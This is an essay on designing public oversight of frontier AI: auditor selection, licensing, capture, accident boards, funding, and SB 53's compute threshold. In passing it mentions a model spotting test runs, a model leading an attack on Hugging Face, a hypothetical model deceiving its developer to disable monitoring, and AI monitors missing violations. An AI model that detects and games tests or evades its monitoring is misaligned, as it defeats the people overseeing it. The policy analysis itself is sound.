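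The Gujarat results are a strong reason to change who assigns and pays the auditor, and Illinois could do this with little new administration. SB 315 already charges large developers a shared fee to cover the state's costs of running the Act. An amendment could add the cost of audits to that fee and let the state pick each auditor from an approved list. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they could no longer reward a lenient report with another contract.

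The best practical objection to a list of auditors is that few organisations can assess a frontier model, and those few often have several roles. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, partners with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. Choosing at random among three or four such bodies is a weak safeguard, and strict conflict-of-interest rules might disqualify all of them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that there is roughly a year and a half between the passage of the Illinois bill and the first audits to build up the expertise. Large accounting and consulting firms will probably enter the market (Anthropic is already working with Accenture), but they know more about running audits than about frontier models.

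Repeat checks would help with both problems. A public testing institute could rerun a random sample of each auditor's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and the state could drop auditors whose results didn't hold up. The institute would need far fewer staff than if it did every audit itself, and new auditors would have a way to earn trust. The institute would also need the same access to the model as the auditors, which only a law or the developer's consent can provide.

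Someone with the power to act must also read the whole report. Requiring that the state receive the unredacted version might cost the least of all the changes to SB 315, and without it the others would be much less effective. Developers will object that a state agency could leak secrets, but applying the Act's rules for auditors, such as reading on the premises, would address most of that risk. The state would have to hire a few people who could understand the reports.

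Companies could improve the accord with even less effort by each publishing its auditor's name, the questions the auditor was asked, and any request for access that the company refused. None of that would reveal how to build a model. If a company left the section on refusals blank, the public would at least know that it had not agreed to be checked.

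## Where in government should oversight sit?

Someone in government has to read the auditors' reports and act on them. The job could go to a new agency that licenses models, the regulators that already supervise banks and hospitals, an office close to the president or prime minister, or a board that investigates accidents. A country should probably have several of these, because they do different jobs. An accident board is the easiest to justify now because it can start work without a good definition of a safe model, which a licensing agency needs and nobody has yet. The United States and Britain have recently favoured offices close to the head of government, which can act quickly but tend to lose influence when the leader's attention moves elsewhere.

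### Licensing models

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to persuade officials before going ahead. Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) this power over medicines in 1938, a year after a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Manufacturers then had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works.

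A company must file its plans with the FDA and wait 30 days before it first tests a drug on people. After the trials, which usually take years, it submits the results and applies for approval. A team of doctors, statisticians and chemists examines the results, sometimes with advice from an outside committee, and a senior official decides. The agency aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application.

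Politicians can overrule the FDA, but they rarely do. In December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, stopped it from letting girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge called her intervention "politically motivated" in April 2013 and ordered the FDA to lift the restriction.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, decides by vote. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Before they vote on a new reactor, the staff review the application, a separate committee of experts gives an opinion and the commission holds a hearing. Southern Company applied in March 2008 to build two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia. The commission voted four to one to grant the licence in February 2012.

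Licensing agencies can be too slow, partly because officials may have to explain to Congress why they approved a harmful product but will seldom hear from the people who would have been helped by a useful product they delayed. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing an application that it filed at the end of 2016. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified the design in early 2023.

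Regulators can also be too lenient. In 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money.

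AI is harder to license than drugs or reactors. A drug is a fixed substance for a particular illness, so a trial can count how many patients recover. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and its abilities change when developers update it or customers connect it to new tools. Unlike a drug, a model can also detect signs that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra identified most of the British institute's test runs as possible tests.

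Engineers can use decades of data on pumps and valves to estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged, and the NRC's benchmark is less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for a frontier model. A reactor also stays in one place, but once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and revoking the licence would not remove the copies.

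An AI licence could start with conditions that inspectors can check today, such as isolating agents during tests and watching them in real time. The licence would have to apply before release, because a licence to sell would not have covered the unreleased model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The FDA sets a good precedent by requiring companies to get clearance for human trials as well as for sale.

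The US government is not moving towards licences. An executive order of June 2026 explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). This is closer to a product recall than to a licence. It could avoid much of the delay that licensing would cause, but officials would have to notice the danger themselves.

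### Would large companies capture the agency?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". An agency depends on companies for information, hires from them and loses staff to them. The companies also follow its decisions much more closely than the public does. Established firms can then use the rules to keep competitors out.

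From 1938, for example, American airlines needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to run scheduled flights between states. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the business, and it approved none. Congress began dismantling the system in 1978.

An AI licensing agency could exclude newcomers even if its officials were fair. If an application cost $50 million, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.5% of it on the application, while a company with $100 million would spend half. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models. Critics wondered whether he wanted protection from competitors, though a developer that believed its technology was dangerous might have asked for the same thing. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026)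 lists the president's adviser David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael among the Trump administration officials who also worry that new rules could reduce competition.

One reply is to exempt small companies or ask less of them. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would vary developers' duties by size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. This would help newcomers, but it could make capture more likely, because an agency with six licensees would hear mostly from them. Exemptions or lighter duties could also let a small developer's dangerous model go unnoticed. A sensible compromise would base safety conditions on what a model can do and the amount of paperwork on the size of the company.

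Fixed terms for an agency's leaders make it harder for a company to get an unfriendly regulator removed by complaining to a president. But this protection depends on courts enforcing it. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whose term ran until 2029. The Supreme Court had already let Trump remove members of two other independent boards while their lawsuits continued. Fixed terms also don't stop regulators from favoring an industry they hope to work for afterwards, so regulators should also face a waiting period before taking such jobs.

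Published reasons are probably the best of these defences because they help people outside the agency challenge it. In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of its 11 outside advisers had accepted the key trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The data and the advisers' objections were public, so Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, could make its own judgement. The next year it limited coverage largely to patients in clinical trials, and in 2024 the manufacturer gave up the drug. For decades, however, the FDA did not routinely publish its rejection letters. An AI agency should publish its reasons for both approvals and refusals, so that a rejected start-up can compare its treatment with Google's.

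Airline licensing was also more open to capture than AI safety licensing would be. The law required the Civil Aeronautics Board to consider whether the public needed another airline, which gave existing airlines an opening to argue that it did not. Congress could forbid an AI agency from considering a new model's effect on existing companies. The risk of capture is a good reason to write the law narrowly, but not a decisive reason to reject licensing, especially since companies already have more influence under voluntary arrangements.

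### Existing regulators and a shared centre

Under the second arrangement, each regulator applies its own law to AI in its own field, and a shared centre tests the underlying models for all of them. A bank regulator could ask the centre how easily criminals can manipulate a model, then decide whether a bank may let the model approve payments. The centre only advises the regulator. A court can overrule the regulator's decision, and so can a minister where the regulator's law allows it.

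The main advantage of using existing regulators is that they already have legal powers and know their industries. The FDA, for example, had authorised about 1,000 medical devices that use AI by the end of 2024, under laws Congress wrote for other devices. This is a fairly close precedent for an AI system that reads X-rays, but a much weaker one for a general-purpose model. A hospital might use such a model to read X-rays, write letters and schedule nurses, and the FDA would examine only its use on X-rays.

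Problems arise in the gaps between regulators. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the insurance company AIG sold large amounts of protection against losses on mortgage securities through a specialist subsidiary. State regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies, while the federal Office of Thrift Supervision, which mainly dealt with savings banks, supervised the whole group. The office didn't understand the danger in time, and the government had to commit about $182 billion to rescue AIG. A frontier developer's internal tests fall into a similar gap, because they happen before any bank, hospital or airline uses the model.

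Obernolte's other bill would strengthen the shared centre by establishing the US government's testing centre, called CAISI until autumn 2026, in law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what the centre gets now but about a quarter of the British institute's budget. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many critical technical experts the centre could hire.

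Congress still has to vote each year to fund what it has authorised. A permanent centre would also need companies to cooperate and regulators to use its results. The FRONTIER Act would fill some of the gaps by requiring independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. It would also replace differing state laws with one set of national standards for developers to follow, but the public could lose protection if those standards turned out weaker than Illinois's. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will have to start again.

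### An office close to the head of government

A president or prime minister can quickly settle disputes between departments. The US task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, is meant to use that authority. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Stan lists its vice chairs as Michael; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

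The White House's AI task force makes recommendations to the president, who decides, so anyone he listens to can in effect overrule it. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for its work, which would end in mid-February 2027. The task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models.

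The task force's members disagree about oversight. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Michael is wary of it. Clayton has said that the task force will assess the risks while preventing overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Kupor told Curi that one outcome might be to divide AI regulation among federal agencies, so an office close to the president could recommend the sector-by-sector arrangement.

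Kupor argues against legislating now because lawmakers would "assume a static set of knowledge" and write rules with unintended consequences. This is a strong objection to putting particular tests into a statute, but a much weaker one to a statute that sets a general standard and lets an agency revise the details. In 1962, for example, Congress told the FDA to require "substantial evidence" that drugs work, and the agency has changed how it judges that evidence many times since.

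Curi also reports that Kupor and other officials think audits and reports to company boards have securities law consequences serious enough to rival government oversight. Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, knows that law well. But securities law mainly protects investors from misleading statements. A company could satisfy its investors' right to know by honestly telling them that its agents might break into other firms, but this would not make those firms any safer.

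Britain's version has more formal authority within government. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Andy Burnham would chair the new AI Cabinet Committee himself. In a Cabinet committee, ministers discuss a proposal, the chair sums up, and the conclusion binds the whole government unless the Cabinet or Prime Minister reopens it. The committee could therefore make the health and business departments follow the same policy, but it would need a minister with a suitable legal power, or a new act of Parliament, to compel a developer.

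The committee's purpose is both to unlock AI's opportunities and to manage it safely, and the rest of the British arrangement shares these two aims. In July the government announced that responsibility for the AI Security Institute would move from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The same office contains the new AI Taskforce, whose job is to spread AI through public services and promote growth, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

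The United States tried a similar combination with nuclear power. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors. Critics came to think it was too friendly to the industry, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The British institute does not license anything, so its conflict is milder. But its findings would now come from the prime minister's own office, and a prime minister who has promised growth from AI may not welcome a finding that the most useful model is unsafe.

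The British government's chosen model for oversight is the Vaccine Taskforce, which it set up in April 2020, eight months before the first patient got a vaccine. This is good evidence that a small team with a prime minister's backing can buy and deliver something quickly. Oversight differs because it has no delivery date and often consists of telling powerful people to wait. Offices of this kind also disappear easily. In 2018, less than two years before COVID-19 appeared, the White House merged its separate pandemic preparedness team into other units.

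### An independent accident board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. Congress created it in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so it could criticise the department's regulators. It has about 400 staff. Its investigators can enter an accident site, examine wreckage and demand records, and the manufacturer and airline usually help with technical questions. The five board members then vote in public on the probable cause, often one to two years after the accident.

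No minister can change that finding. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the courts could not review it either, because it has no legal consequences. The law also bars lawyers from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. People therefore risk less by being candid with the board than they would in an investigation like California's into OpenAI, where any answer may become evidence.

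The board can only recommend changes, so it fails when nobody acts on its recommendations. It began calling for automatic train control after a collision in Connecticut in 1969. Congress made such systems compulsory on many lines in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them at the end of 2020. The transport secretary must, however, reply formally to a recommendation within 90 days. Without a similar duty to reply, an AI company could ignore an oversight body's report.

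An accident board for AI would have a harder job than an aviation board in some respects. The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders, but AI developers have no general duty to keep the model and its logs for investigators. OpenAI had deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack before METR could run it. Some AI failures, such as a model giving slightly bad advice to millions of people, will also have no obvious site to investigate. Investigators have been able to learn from air disasters because each one was limited. If the worst AI accident would be far larger, the board would have to learn mainly from near misses.

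Near misses are useful only if someone studies them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that planes and helicopters had come close to each other near the same airport 15,214 times in about three years. The aviation regulator had access to the data but had not acted on the pattern. An AI board should be able to compare incidents from all developers before anyone is hurt.

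The closest precedent in computing, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, had little protection for its independence. It began work in 2022 on the NTSB's model and severely criticized Microsoft's security in a report in April 2024. It could not compel evidence, and it belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, which dismissed all its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese attacks on telephone companies. An AI board would need its own statute and budget, and the power to demand evidence and to order a developer to preserve a model. METR's visit to OpenAI shows that a small team can learn a lot even without those powers. The board would give regulators and judges facts that the developer had not selected, though it would not stop a dangerous release.

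### What legislatures and courts must be able to check

A legislature needs to be able to see the work it funds. Some test results must stay secret, but a few members can read them in private, as the congressional intelligence committees do with classified reports. This access is particularly important if Clayton's task force becomes permanent, because a president's advisers can keep much of their advice confidential. British MPs can question the Prime Minister at the Liaison Committee, but they do not normally see Cabinet committee papers. Parliament could require the AI Security Institute to report to it directly, so that the next warning letter could be published without Burnham's permission.

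Courts need a decision to review and a law to judge it by. A company that lost a licence could ask a court whether the agency had the power to act, followed its procedures and had evidence for its conclusion. Courts are less useful against an informal request from the White House, because there may be no formal order to challenge. The Supreme Court also held in 1992 that the main law on challenging federal agencies does not cover the president's own decisions.

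Since 2024, American judges have had to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, without deferring to the agency that enforces it. Congress would therefore be wise to state whether an AI law covers models in development, to avoid the argument Europe is now having over the same question.

Emergency orders are harder to check because a hearing beforehand may take too long. The NRC can make an urgent order effective immediately and hear the operator's objections afterwards. An AI law could let the oversight agency do the same, but have each order lapse after perhaps 30 days unless a judge extends it. The judge would need to see the full test results and hear from an expert who works for neither the agency nor the company.

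## How can public bodies keep pace with the technology?

Public bodies will usually know less about a new model than the company that trained it, but they can catch up faster. To do so, they need expert staff, steady funding, rules that can be revised quickly, and their own computers. The evidence is strongest for funding. The FDA roughly halved its review times for new drugs after Congress let it charge companies fees in 1992. Rules are harder to keep current. For example, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used too little computation to count as frontier models under California's SB 53.

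### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change the course of a new technology, but it does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built industries and habits around the technology, and change is slow and expensive.

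Leaded petrol is a good example. When American companies began selling it in 1923, it would have been easy to stop. Some doctors suspected it was dangerous but could not prove it. By the 1970s scientists had good evidence that it harmed children, but engineers had designed cars and refineries around the additive. The United States did not finish banning it in fuel for ordinary cars until 1996.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse and to look actively for signs that they had been wrong. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

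AI fits the dilemma only partly. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it overnight, even long after release. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and an office that has dismissed the staff who did a job by hand cannot easily go back.

The "evidence dilemma" in the International AI Safety Report is a modern version of the same problem. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), presents SB 53 as a way to reduce it. Under the law, developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the state checks their claims and uses the evidence to write better laws later. This is close to Collingridge's advice, because a duty to disclose is much easier to undo than a ban. This approach works only if the state employs people who can understand the evidence and the law covers the right models.

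### Hiring people who understand the models

The UK AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The main US federal pay scale was capped at $195,200. OpenAI's employees received shares worth an average of about $1.5 million each that year, on top of their salaries, according to the Wall Street Journal. An experienced researcher who leaves such a company for either government gives up most of their income.

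The British institute has recruited well anyway. It can offer work on unreleased models from several competing companies, which no single company can, and some people who have already made money in the industry care more about the work than the salary. Pay is only part of the problem. *Governance of AI* (Felt and Pan, 2026) lists slow hiring and poor training among the US government's difficulties, and adds that the government has restructured or closed some of its technology units in recent years.

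Congress has let some agencies pay more. Since 2016 the FDA has been able to pay scientific staff up to the president's salary of $400,000, and banking regulators set their own pay scales. These agencies still can't match OpenAI's pay, but people take a much smaller pay cut to work for them. The House bill on the AI testing centre would instead cap hiring, which is an odd way to save money at a body whose main asset is its staff.

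Secondments are another way to get around government pay limits. A 1970 law lets American agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and certain nonprofits for up to two years, extendable to four, and the home institution can keep paying them. The US Tech Force, a newer programme, is meant to bring roughly 1,000 technical experts into government for limited terms. Felt and Pan warn that it will not fix the long-term shortage. Its recruits are also supposed to help agencies carry out AI projects, so few may ever examine a frontier model.

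Short terms bring in current knowledge, but many officials will soon be looking for a job in the industry they oversee. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one member of its writing group had gone to Anthropic and another to the California Office of Emergency Services, while a member of its advisory group had joined OpenAI. There is no sign that these moves affected the report, but a regulator with the same turnover would have to manage the conflicts of interest.

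Evidence from other fields suggests that the effect of possible private employment on officials depends on their job. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), who followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that the prospect of a private job was generally associated with tougher enforcement, though evidence from some groups of cases suggested the opposite. Lawyers can impress future employers by winning cases, while examiners can please them by granting patents. Officials who approve AI releases are more like the examiners, so they need stricter rules than AI evaluators, who can impress employers by finding faults that everyone else missed.

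A rule from American bank supervision would suit this second group. A senior examiner who led a bank's examination for at least two of their last 12 months in the job may not work for that bank for a year after leaving. People coming in also need rules, because they often own shares in their old employer. US law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but lets those who must sell assets postpone the capital gains tax. This costs the government little and makes it easier for people to join. A very long ban on returning to industry would be a mistake because it would deter most good candidates, who are in the middle of their careers.

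### Charging the industry for oversight

In the 1980s the FDA had too few reviewers, and patients with AIDS were dying while drugs waited for approval. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for their applications, factories and products. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. Congress also required the government to keep up its own spending on drug review, so that the fees would add to public funding rather than replace it. The application fee started at $100,000 and had reached about $4.7 million by 2026.

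The agency used the money mainly to hire, and its drug review staff grew from about 1,300 when the fees began to well over 2,000 within ten years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Reviews were already getting faster before the fees began, and Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the law accounted for roughly two thirds of the improvement.

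The evidence on safety is mixed. The GAO found that 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the law were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% in the eight years after it, a difference too small to mean much. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, and withdrawals are so rare that a few drugs could change the result. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if officials rushed to meet deadlines.

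Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had led to the loss of at most 56,000. These figures depend on many assumptions, but they are a reminder that delaying access also kills people.

Regulatory capture is harder to measure than speed. Industry fees now pay for about two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. The fee programme expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its targets with the companies that pay. If Congress let the programme lapse, the FDA would have to dismiss many reviewers, so it has a strong reason to reach agreement. The fees also affected which work got done, because for the first ten years the FDA could not spend them on monitoring drugs already on sale, when many side effects first appear. Companies had a say in the agency's priorities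 that patients lacked for years, though this does not show that they bought approvals.

For AI, an annual levy would be safer than a charge per application because its amount would not depend on how many models the agency approved or how quickly. A levy of 0.05% on a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue would raise $30 million, three times what the US testing centre receives. The legislature could fix the formula in law and keep developers out of negotiations over how the agency spends the money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, under a statute that sets the amount it must collect.

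### Rules that can change without a new law

A statute gives companies the most certainty but is the slowest to revise, since only the legislature can amend it. Lawmakers can instead delegate the details to an agency. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the amount of training compute above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, though the European Parliament or member governments can object. Codes of practice, such as the EU's, can be even more detailed because they are not themselves law, but companies can refuse to sign them.

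California twice considered delegating updates to its AI legislation. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold by regulation. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the threshold in the statute would have stayed in force until the agency acted, so a delay would not have left the law without one. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of a later draft, lawmakers replaced this power with a request for an annual report with recommendations from the Department of Technology.

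An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a rule even if nobody is pressing them to. American drug fees expire every five years, and Congress has used the renewals to fix mistakes such as the ban on spending the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. But a useful law can lapse because politicians are busy arguing about something else. An American law protecting companies that shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress did not revive it until November. Expiry dates are therefore better suited to new restrictions that may prove unnecessary than to duties such as incident reporting, which will be useful whatever happens.

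#### The threshold in SB 53

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer.

Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.) A model that took 6 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would therefore total 1.1 × 10^26 and be covered. Anthropic's figures also include later training, according to a clarification mentioned by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's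 Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Most of the models therefore fall below the threshold even with later training counted.

SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. A company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a single frontier model, and Anthropic's largest models may well exceed the threshold. Anthropic would then still have the duties that apply to the whole company, such as publishing a safety framework. But an event counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves a frontier model. If a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, deceived Anthropic to disable its monitoring, SB 53 would not require the company to report it.

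The gap is likely to grow as training methods improve. Replying to backslashN on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that new methods could now produce an equally capable model with about a third as many, which would put it almost exactly at the law's threshold. Nesov's earlier estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models now looks several times too high, which suggests that even well-informed outsiders cannot tell which models the law covers.

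In 2025 people mostly worried that a fixed compute threshold would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning forecast that year that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 training operations by the end of 2028, which could have been more than a small agency could handle. Developers may yet train that many. But over time a fixed threshold can also catch wasteful models of little importance while missing efficient ones that are dangerous.

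The legislature acknowledged in the Act's findings, quoted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation. It did not anticipate that frontier models from one of the largest companies would fall below the Act's threshold within a year.

#### What other tests would catch

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies that meet both the compute test and the $500 million revenue test (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). If the law dropped the compute test and covered every general-purpose model from a developer above the revenue threshold, it would include all the Claude models, however little compute Anthropic used to train them. Revenue is also easy to verify, since companies already report it to tax authorities.

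A revenue test would miss valuable companies that have no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was worth $32 billion in 2025 without a product on the market. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, could include such companies through several alternative tests of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in research spending, and a compute threshold that a commission could adjust.

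Capability tests directly measure whether a model can do something dangerous, which is what the public cares about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. A law could require stricter security once the increase passed a certain level, whether training the model took 10^24 operations or 10^27.

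However, a developer can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and by then it may already have been running inside the company. The state's criteria for reviewing the definitions, set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, favour tests that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let a developer know early whether the law applies. Capability tests do badly on simplicity and early notice.

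AI capability is also hard to measure. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. A ten-point gain on a benchmark might be trivial at one end of the scale and enormous at the other. This is a good reason not to tie legal duties to a general score. The problem matters less for a trigger based on a specific task, which needs only a line between acceptable and unacceptable results, though people can still disagree about where to draw it.

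OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but points out drawbacks to basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, when models learn much of what they can do in science and programming, so a limit on loss alone could miss a large gain in ability.

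The best arrangement is probably for officials to use revenue, research spending or compute to decide which companies must report and submit their models for testing, and then use the results to decide which models need stricter safeguards. A company whose models proved harmless would lose some time to testing but would not face rules meant for dangerous models. Officials would also need to regularly review the thresholds for including companies. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much of AI's improvement comes from more compute and how much from better software. If software's share grew, that would be a sign that a compute threshold was going out of date.

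California will be slow to respond even if its officials notice the problem at once. The Department of Technology's first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The legislature would then have to pass a bill, which would normally take effect in January 2028 unless two thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent. By then, 13 months would have passed since Kaplan's statement, long enough for several new generations of models.

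### Public computers and AI for regulators

A public body with its own computers can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. It can also train small models with deliberate flaws and check whether auditors find the flaws. To test closed models, it still needs the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

Britain has gone furthest in helping its public bodies keep pace. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, and the AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing of this kind. The institute also gives away Inspect, the software it built for running evaluations, so smaller countries don't have to build their own. California plans a public cluster called CalCompute to support research and safety testing but has not yet built it. A report on its design and funding is due on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

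Regulators can also use AI to read more than their staff could. Brazil's Alice system scans public purchasing for signs of fraud and error. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and prompted 203 audits of contracts worth about €4.15 billion, according to the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026). Processing an audit used to take 400 days and now takes eight. People still decide whether anyone did something wrong in the purchases Alice flags.

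Few governments have followed. The OECD survey, which covers 2023 and 2024, found that 31 of 36 countries used AI for internal administration but only 12 used it for oversight and accountability. Part of the reason is sensible caution. FDA staff told CNN in 2025 that Elsa, the agency's new AI assistant, sometimes invented studies. Such errors are more serious in a drug review, where they could harm patients, than in a meeting summary.

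In AI oversight, the obvious task for such software is to search agents' transcripts, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. Officials would have to measure how much the software overlooked, for instance by planting known violations among the transcripts. Even GPT-6.2 Astra missed at least 19% in the British institute's tests. A second model would probably overlook many of the same violations, because companies train their models on much of the same text in similar ways. The two together would therefore probably miss more than the 4% or so (0.19 × 0.19) expected if each missed 19% independently.

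The more serious problem is that the best models for this work come from the companies under investigation. If an investigator uses OpenAI's model to examine OpenAI, the queries might reveal to the company what the investigator is looking for. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to US federal agencies for $1 for the first year. That price gives agencies a strong incentive to build their work around these models, and replacing them later could be expensive. Relations between an agency and its supplier can also break down, and Felt and Pan cite the dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the Defense Department over the military use of Claude.

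Open-weight models on public computers avoid much of this. The OECD points out that governments can then keep their data in a closed environment and depend less on one supplier. But these models are some months behind the strongest ones, and several of the best are Chinese. Some governments already restrict DeepSeek's models. For routine screening, a slightly weaker model is usually good enough. Where investigators need the strongest model available, they should at least use one from a competitor of the company they are examining, under a contract that stops the supplier from reading their queries.

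### Does faster rule-making sacrifice fairness?

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the main ones before the rule takes effect. The 16 major rules that the Government Accountability Office reviewed in 2009 had taken about four years on average. But consultation catches mistakes and gives people outside the industry a chance to object. If an agency can rewrite its rules every few months, the largest companies will have lawyers ready each time, while a small developer or a patients' group may not notice the change.

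California has shown how quickly a government can produce proposals. In September 2026, Governor Newsom rejected a tougher AI law and called for a panel of experts. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the panel's recommendations came out on 18 November. They include a power to shut down dangerous systems when companies refuse to act. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Two months is impressive for a report, but the announcement names only four outside experts. The legislature would have to hold a much wider discussion before giving officials such powers.

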